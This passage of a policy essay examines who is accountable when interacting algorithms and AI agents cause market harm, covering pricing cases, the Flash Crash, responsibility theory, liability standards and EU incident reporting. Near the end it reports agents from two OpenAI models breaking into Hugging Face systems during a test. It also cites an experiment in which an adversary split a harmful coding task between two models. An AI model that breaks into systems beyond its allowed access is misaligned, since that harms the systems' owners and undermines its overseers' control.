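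Agents can also cause harm without correlated errors. In a bank run, each depositor has reason to withdraw if the others are about to. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested language models in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding campaigns, and found substantial fragility across model families, even though the agents had no instructions to destabilise anything. Using models from different vendors would therefore not remove the problem.

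The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, raised both kinds of concern in April 2025. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reports the committee's concern that firms' programs could converge on similar strategies and amplify price swings. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) reports its warning that programs that learn volatility is profitable might deliberately bring about crises. The planning simulations show one way this could happen.

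The authorities' own evidence mostly covers how many firms use AI and where they get it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of financial firms already used AI, but only 2 per cent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Three suppliers made up 44 per cent of the outside model providers that firms named. These figures show that shared models could become a problem, but not that any firms have traded alike because of them. In May 2026, a session at the Atlanta Fed's conference *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* still treated the link between shared models and herding as an open question.

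International bodies have asked for information more than for changes in conduct. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of these authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. The International Organization of Securities Commissions published a survey of AI uses and risks in March 2025 but proposed no new duties.

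In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities and exchanges review circuit breakers and the deposits traders must put up, and that large investors outside banking disclose more about their use of AI. It also wanted authorities to map which firms depend on the same data, models and suppliers. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in January 2026 for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

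Mapping shared suppliers would be a good start, because existing order records can't show which firms use the same one. EU rules require firms to attach a code to orders that an algorithm generates, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms could run the same underlying model under unrelated codes. Eschenbaum could detect the effect of shared bidding software on Australian batteries only because the supplier of much of that software was known.

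Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, recommends the larger change of dividing markets in a way that preserves a human fallback. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or anticipate the agents, which would make prices harder to interpret. Dividing markets would limit the damage from a failure that nobody foresaw, but it also leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each part.

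### Whether manipulation law applies

Holding back is almost certainly lawful. Traders generally have no duty to act on what they know, and the Sherman Act, which also covers financial markets, requires an agreement. Extending the law would be difficult because even competing speculators trade cautiously to avoid giving away their information. In the simulation, speculators buy 167 units under competition and 125 under a cartel. An authority applying such a benchmark to a real market would have to know what each trader knew at the time.

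A person who created a bubble by buying shares to draw others in and then selling to them could break section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act, which forbids trading that moves a price "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. The broader ban on securities fraud requires an intent to deceive, though most courts accept recklessness instead. US courts disagree about whether a bad purpose alone can make genuine trades manipulative.

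A firm whose program discovered the scheme by itself would have no such purpose at first. Its defence would weaken if its staff saw the program repeatedly buying into a rise and selling to trend-followers, and let it keep running. In the case against Navinder Sarao, emails to a programmer were evidence of intent, but a self-taught program may leave no similar evidence.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain has largely kept, depends less on intent. Trading can count as manipulation if it gives misleading signals or is likely to hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level, whatever the trader intended. The trader has a defence if it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. This is close to an outcome standard, but an authority still has to connect the artificial price to a particular trader. If five programs each did a fifth of the buying, each might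 look normal on its own.

Firms could find some of these problems before an authority has to. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. If a firm included rival learning programs and trend-followers in its simulation, it might see a bubble form before any investor lost money, and an authority could later ask for the results. Over-pruning would be harder to notice in the same simulation because it would look like careful traders making slightly higher profits than expected.

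## The cases compared: which standard suits an outcome no one planned

The table compares the main cases by how the harm arose, who could have seen it coming and who answered for it.

| Case | How it arose | Who could have foreseen it | Who answered | Under what rule | What reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $23.7 million book | Two pricing rules multiplied | Either seller, by checking its listing | Nobody | None | Somebody reset one price |
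| Naming-game groups | A small bias grew through memory | Nobody before the first group tests | Nobody | None | Nothing so far |
| Simulated sellers | Programs stopped undercutting each other | Programmers, since about 2020 | Nobody | None | Fines; less data on rivals |
| German petrol stations | Margins rose where every local rival seemed to use software | Hardly anyone in 2017 | Nobody | None without an agreement | Nothing so far |
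| Atlantic City hotels | Allegedly, pooled data and shared advice | The hotels and Cendyn, if the claims are true | Undecided | Sherman Act, section 1 | Nothing so far |
| RealPage landlords | Allegedly, pooled data and shared advice | RealPage and the landlords, if the claims are true | RealPage and many landlords, by settlement | Mainly the Sherman Act | Limits on confidential data; effect on rents unknown |
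| Flash Crash | A large sale, rapid reselling and simultaneous pauses | No single firm | Sarao | Bans on spoofing and fraud | A trading pause; later, price bands |
| Knight Capital | Old code on one server | Knight | Knight | Market access rule | Nothing in time |
| Crypto crash, 2025 | Forced sales set off more forced sales | The exchanges | Binance, by choice | None | Partial repayment; a new valuation method |

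No court or regulator in these cases held anyone to account for the interaction itself. Sarao was penalized for deceptive orders and Knight for missing controls, RealPage and the landlords settled claims about shared data, and Binance paid for losses tied to its own valuation rule. An investigator could describe each of these faults, proven or alleged, without mentioning how other firms' programs reacted.

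### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how little that person may have known. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets each individual off too lightly.

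Thompson preferred to judge people individually. He held an official responsible if the official's act or omission helped cause the result and neither compulsion nor reasonable ignorance excused it. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done it, because accepting it would mean that a wrong many people were willing to commit was nobody's fault. This is a good reply to a landlord who says that RealPage would have found other customers. It is a weaker reply to a market maker that stopped trading in the Flash Crash, because the market maker's defence is that pausing was right.

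Ignorance is a better excuse for competitors than for officials, because officials share files and a chain of command. But Thompson would still blame an official who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. By that test, a petrol brand that installs pricing software today has less of an excuse than one that did so in 2017.

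In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing and added three habits that help people avoid answering for software: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and selling programs under licences that keep ownership with the maker while disclaiming liability. She also separated accountability from compensation. A victim's loss is a fixed sum, so whatever one person pays reduces what the others owe. But one person's blame does not reduce another's, so two people who ignore the same warning can both be fully to blame.

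Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a new gap in responsibility. He held that a maker or operator is responsible for a machine only if they can understand and control what it does. A program that keeps learning in use may follow rules that its maker did not write and cannot read, so nobody has enough control to be blamed. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to deal with the gap.

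Critics answer that people choose to use machines they cannot predict, and are responsible for that choice. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that a responsibility gap appears only if people arrange their practices so that nobody is accountable. This argument is right about the duty to watch a program and stop it if necessary, but it is less convincing about blame for a particular result, because knowing that something might go wrong is a weak reason to blame someone for everything that does.

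Interaction can produce a gap even when the agents don't learn. The booksellers' rules never changed, and anyone could have understood either one in a minute, but each seller knew only their own.

Luciano Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) separates responsibility from blame. Floridi considers harms that result from many actions, each morally neutral by itself, in a network of people and programs. His rule traces the harm back through the network and makes every participant that contributed fully responsible by default, whatever it intended. A participant can avoid responsibility by showing that it was not involved. Everyone must know the rule in advance, so that they have a reason to correct the network before it does harm.

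The rule seems unfair to a firm that contributed little and behaved properly. Floridi can reply that the rule does not condemn the firm, but this is easier to accept if the firm must change a setting than if it must pay millions. The rule also creates a practical problem among competitors. If petrol stations were responsible for one another's margins, they would have a reason to discuss pricing, which competition authorities try to prevent.

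### Three firms and one loss

Dividing responsibility by causal contribution is hard when each firm's effect depends on what the others do, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose firm A wants to sell a large block of shares, and firms B and C normally stand ready to buy. The price holds if both stay in the market, but if either has paused when A sells, it collapses, costing investors $12 million. A pause does no harm unless A sells. In this case, A sells while both B and C are paused.

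| Way of measuring each firm's contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided if this firm alone had acted differently | $12m | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if C paused only because B did | $12m | $12m | 0 |
| Loss this firm would have caused by itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over every order of joining | $8m | $2m | $2m |

The first row uses the ordinary "but for" test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without one firm's act. If B had stayed, C's pause would still have caused the collapse, so B is not responsible under this test, and neither is C, for the same reason. B escapes responsibility only because C also paused. If C had stayed, B's pause would have been necessary for the loss, and B, like A, would have been responsible for all $12 million.

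The answer also depends on whether the investigator accounts for how the other firms would have reacted. In the second row, C paused because it saw B leave. If B had stayed, C would have stayed too and nobody would have lost money. B is therefore responsible for the whole loss if the investigator accounts for C's reaction, and for none of it if the investigator treats C's pause as fixed.

The last row uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To calculate it, an investigator imagines the firms joining one at a time in every possible order, and assigns each loss to the firm whose arrival triggers it. A triggers the loss in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. These shares always add up to the total. But the investigator needs to know the loss for every combination of firms. Three firms have 8 combinations, while the 250 or so that traded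 E-minis during the Flash Crash have about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵. The investigator could sample some of them, but the loss for each would still depend on a guess about how the remaining firms would have behaved. The Shapley value also measures only causes, so a prudent pause and a reckless one count the same.

Even a full record may not settle who caused a failure. Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues examined tasks that teams of AI agents had failed. The best AI method identified the agent at fault 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but human experts who spent more than 30 hours on the logs were still unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of cases. Some of those failures may not have been any single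 agent's fault.

Courts often avoid dividing the loss themselves by letting a victim recover all of it from any one wrongdoer, who can then claim a share from the others. That protects the victim, but the court first needs a standard for deciding who the wrongdoers are.

### Five standards, three cases

The table assumes that the hotel guests' allegations are true.

| Standard | Hotels | Petrol stations | Flash Crash |
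|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or intent | Hotels and Cendyn pay | Nobody, on present evidence | Sarao pays |
| Fault in design or supervision | Hotels that never checked the results, and Cendyn | Brands and vendors that ignored later warnings | Perhaps Waddell & Reed |
| Strict liability | Every participating hotel, and Cendyn | Every station using the software in affected markets, or its vendor | The large seller, the fast traders and the firms that paused |
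| Distance from a benchmark | Hotels give up the excess | Stations give up the excess or change their software | Exchanges halt trading or cancel extreme trades |
| Duties on the market operator | No operator; Cendyn comes closest | No operator; the state would have to act | The exchanges act |

### Agreement or intent

Under a ban on agreements, firms know before they act what to avoid. A hotel manager can refuse to share data with rivals, and a trader can decide not to place orders meant to deceive. Anyone who breaks such a rule has made a choice, which helps justify heavy penalties.

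But under this standard, liability depends on how the harm arose, not how large it was. The Atlantic City guests can claim triple damages if they are right, while German drivers who paid more because stations undercut each other less can claim nothing. In the Flash Crash, the person liable under the standard was a trader who probably contributed little to the crash. The standard may also encourage firms to replace shared software with separate learning programs, which could keep prices just as high with less legal risk.

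Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, calls machine behaviour "deviant" if it departs from accepted norms, even when it breaks no rule. For example, two agents may distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything clearly illegal. The category is useful because it lets an authority recognise a harm without inventing an offence.

### Fault in design or supervision

A fault standard becomes stricter as research reveals new risks, and it takes each party's role into account. Nugteren proposes dividing responsibility by what each party can see. Companies that make models would document how the models interact and disclose where they have not tested this. Companies that build or use agents would test them in the settings where they operate.

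No company can test its agents with every agent they might interact with, but Nugteren argues that it becomes harder to claim that interaction was unforeseeable as common protocols connect agents from different suppliers. The brief supports this with a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, while either model alone did so in under 3 per cent. But that experiment studied misuse. An adversary split a harmful task between the models, so a person intended the result. The naming game is better evidence that testing agents separately can miss an unplanned outcome.

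The main problem with a fault standard is that every firm can act carefully and still contribute to the harm, as the market makers that paused in the Flash Crash did. A court could reasonably fault Waddell & Reed for setting no price limit, but that would deal with only part of the crash. In the hotel case, a fault standard would require new law, because US antitrust law has no offence of careless pricing.

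In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced its AI system's output, the court would have presumed that it had. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

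The directive would have done little for victims of interacting systems. The presumption linked a company's fault to its own system's output, but the victim still had to prove that this output caused the damage, which is the hard step in the three-firm example.

### Paying without fault

Strict liability makes those who profit from a risky activity pay for the harm it does. This gives them a reason to do less of it as well as to do it carefully. Victims do not have to show what each firm knew. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for defective consumer software, partly because the makers are best placed to prevent defects.

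With several contributors, though, it is hard to set the right payment. Suppose any one of three firms could prevent a $12 million loss by spending $5 million. If they share the loss equally, each owes $4 million, so none has a reason to spend the $5 million. Charging each firm the full $12 million would give all three a reason to act, but would collect three times the damage. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that dividing a joint result exactly among the members of a team cannot, in general, give every member the right incentive.

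Strict liability could also make a crash worse, because a market maker that had to pay for every crash in which it was trading would leave at the first sign of trouble, or stop making markets. The standard suits petrol pricing somewhat better, since a station can switch off its software without endangering anyone. But the second station to adopt the software would be paying for an effect that occurs only when both stations use it.

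The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not solely for professional use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so hotel guests, petrol buyers and investors could not use it to recover such losses.

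The directive could matter when interacting systems injure someone. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) imagine two self-driving cars from different manufacturers approaching each other. One avoids collisions by veering left and the other by veering right, so they hit each other. Either rule might have avoided a collision with a human driver. Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use together with it. It is arguable whether two cars that meet on a road are "used together".

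If both cars were defective, an injured passenger could claim the full amount from either manufacturer. The directive also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it still requires a defect in a particular product, so if each car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the passenger would have no claim under the directive, even though the combination was dangerous.

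### Distance from a benchmark

Drivers pay the same extra euro whether fuel stations agreed to charge it, learned to charge it or drifted into charging it. Under an outcome standard, these cases are treated alike, and the authority does not have to determine how much each cause contributed.

The choice of benchmark can greatly change the estimated excess. The Atlantic City guests say the hotels charged 25 per cent more in 2022 than in 2019. On that basis, a $150 room would have cost $120 in 2019, an excess of $30. Adjusting for the 14 per cent rise in consumer prices raises the earlier price to about $137 and reduces the excess to $13. Neither $120 nor $137 is the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand in 2022. A comparison with similar markets, such as German stations without pricing software, understates the excess if prices there are already too high.

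Prices can also be high for innocent reasons, such as a shortage, a good location or high costs that the authority has underestimated. A seller that buys faster software can raise everyone's prices without threatening anybody, and the authority would have to decide whether that counts as innocent. The regret audit avoids part of the problem by measuring the profit each seller passed up, but it still requires the seller's costs.

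These uncertainties are a good reason to leave the measuring to a specialised authority that can demand cost data, and to avoid punishing firms based on the result. Britain's competition authority is an existing model. It can investigate a whole market and order changes if features of that market harm competition, even if no firm has broken the law. After such an investigation in 2009, the airport company BAA had to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports.

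Taking only the excess profit is lenient toward a firm that has made a mistake, but it deters little. If an authority finds one case in four, a firm that doesn't check the prices its software sets can expect to keep three-quarters of the excess. An order to change the software and report the results would reduce the incentive to ignore those prices, and the authority could fine a firm that disobeyed it.

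In a market crash, a benchmark is easier to apply because the recent price is public. It works best there as a trigger for halting trading, since cancelling trades afterwards takes bargains away from buyers who did nothing wrong.

### Duties on whoever runs the market

For crashes, holding the market operator accountable is the strongest of the five standards, because the operator can limit a harm before anyone has explained it. CME's software paused futures trading in the Flash Crash without identifying who was selling or why. The operator may also be the only party that sees every order, and its rules apply to all participants.

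Many groups of agents have no operator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet in open environments with no central authority. Its central point is that controls move further out of any single organisation's reach with each setting. Knight's servers belonged to one firm, and the futures exchange had shared rules. Petrol stations are closer to the open setting, because nobody admits them to the market or can remove their prices.

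In Germany, the nearest thing to an operator is the cartel office's price database. The office could publish prices with a delay, which would slow the stations' reactions to one another. But drivers would also see old prices, and stations could still watch a nearby rival's sign. In the hotel case, booking websites see many rates but do not control what hotels charge elsewhere. Cendyn could change its recommendations, but it would be regulating a system from which it allegedly profits.

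Giving operators a duty to prevent harm has another weakness, because they may profit from the activity they are supposed to police. Crypto exchanges earn fees from customers who borrow to trade, and online marketplaces often take a percentage of each sale. Operators with this duty therefore need a supervisor. In the United States, private lawsuits are a poor substitute for one because courts have generally held stock exchanges immune when they regulate their own markets.

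### Reporting an incident that involves several systems

None of these standards helps if nobody notices the harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A separate article covers general-purpose AI, meaning broadly capable models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for these models.

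According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The unaltered system would be valuable evidence when harm arises from agents interacting, because a routine update can destroy the combination that produced the harm.

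Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft for focusing on single systems and also on single events, since harm can build up over many small ones. Both criticisms are largely fair, though the draft can be read somewhat more broadly. It covers indirect causes, and the Commission says it wants to align reporting with the OECD, whose definition of an incident includes a "series of events" involving "one or more AI systems".

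The causation test is a bigger obstacle. The draft counts a system as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In the three-firm example, A would have to report and B and C would not, assuming the duty applied to these firms at all. If a fourth firm had been selling as much as A, the loss would have occurred even with any one of the four removed, and on a strict reading none of them would have to report.

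The duty also covers only certain harms and uses. The serious harms it lists include death, damage to health, serious damage to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A high price is not on the list, and a crash that reverses within 20 minutes is not irreversible. The high-risk uses described in the European Commission's *AI Act* include CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. Share trading and petrol pricing are not high-risk uses under the Act.

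Article 73's reporting duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX and is not among the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended law, so the reporting duty formally applies already. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so the duty may have little practical effect until those rules apply. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

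A parallel reporting duty for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models is already in use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on two OpenAI models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July 2026. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Several agents took part, but one company ran them all, so there was no doubt about who should report.

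Even this duty has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the code of practice sets deadlines of 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but no clear deadline for unintended behaviour that has done no measurable harm. When agents interact, the best time to report such behaviour is often at this stage, before a small effect has grown.

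When several companies are involved, each can report only what its own logs show. Nugteren adds that makers of general-purpose models report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so no authority sees the whole interaction. The 2026 amendments partly address this. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. This brings together reports about one company's products, but not reports about products from different companies.

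### Registers and shared records

Chiodo and Müller propose a register of algorithmic systems, introduced in phases, so that authorities know which programs are operating before anything goes wrong. They also propose licences for developers and users, and requirements to monitor programs in use. They argue that reducing the number of systems reduces the number of possible interactions by a larger proportion. Going from a hundred programs to fifty, for example, cuts the number of pairs from 4,950 to 1,225, or about a quarter as many.

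However, having fewer programs is not always safer, as the shared bidding software for Australian batteries showed. A register is therefore more useful for identifying who shares a supplier than for reducing the number of systems. The census proposed for German petrol stations would identify this. A licence would be less useful, because examiners would approve each program separately.

Nugteren wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers, and companies to keep structured logs that let investigators reconstruct interactions between agents from different companies. The AI Office would develop procedures for joint investigations, starting with voluntary pilots. This could be slow. The US audit trail for share orders took eight years to start, even though the industry already had supervisors, common formats and registered firms.

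To test what caused a harm, investigators would need to rerun events with one firm's behaviour changed. This would require records of which version of each program was running and what information it had received, in addition to what it did. For a language model, that means keeping the instructions and stored notes as well as the outputs. Exact reruns may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the duty to preserve evidence would have to extend to suppliers.

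Access to these records needs strict limits. A shared log of rivals' prices, costs and instructions would be the kind of confidential pool that the hotel guests complain about. Companies could keep their own logs in a common format and hand them over only to an authority or a market operator during an investigation. That would protect competition but make problems harder for outsiders to find.

Outsiders without access to the programs explained the book prices and discovered the rise in petrol margins. Fernández Ashman et al. and Nugteren therefore want researchers, users and civil society groups to have a formal way to report suspected incidents, which the draft guidance does not provide. An authority would have to sort good reports from bad ones, but it would learn about patterns that don't appear in any single company's log.
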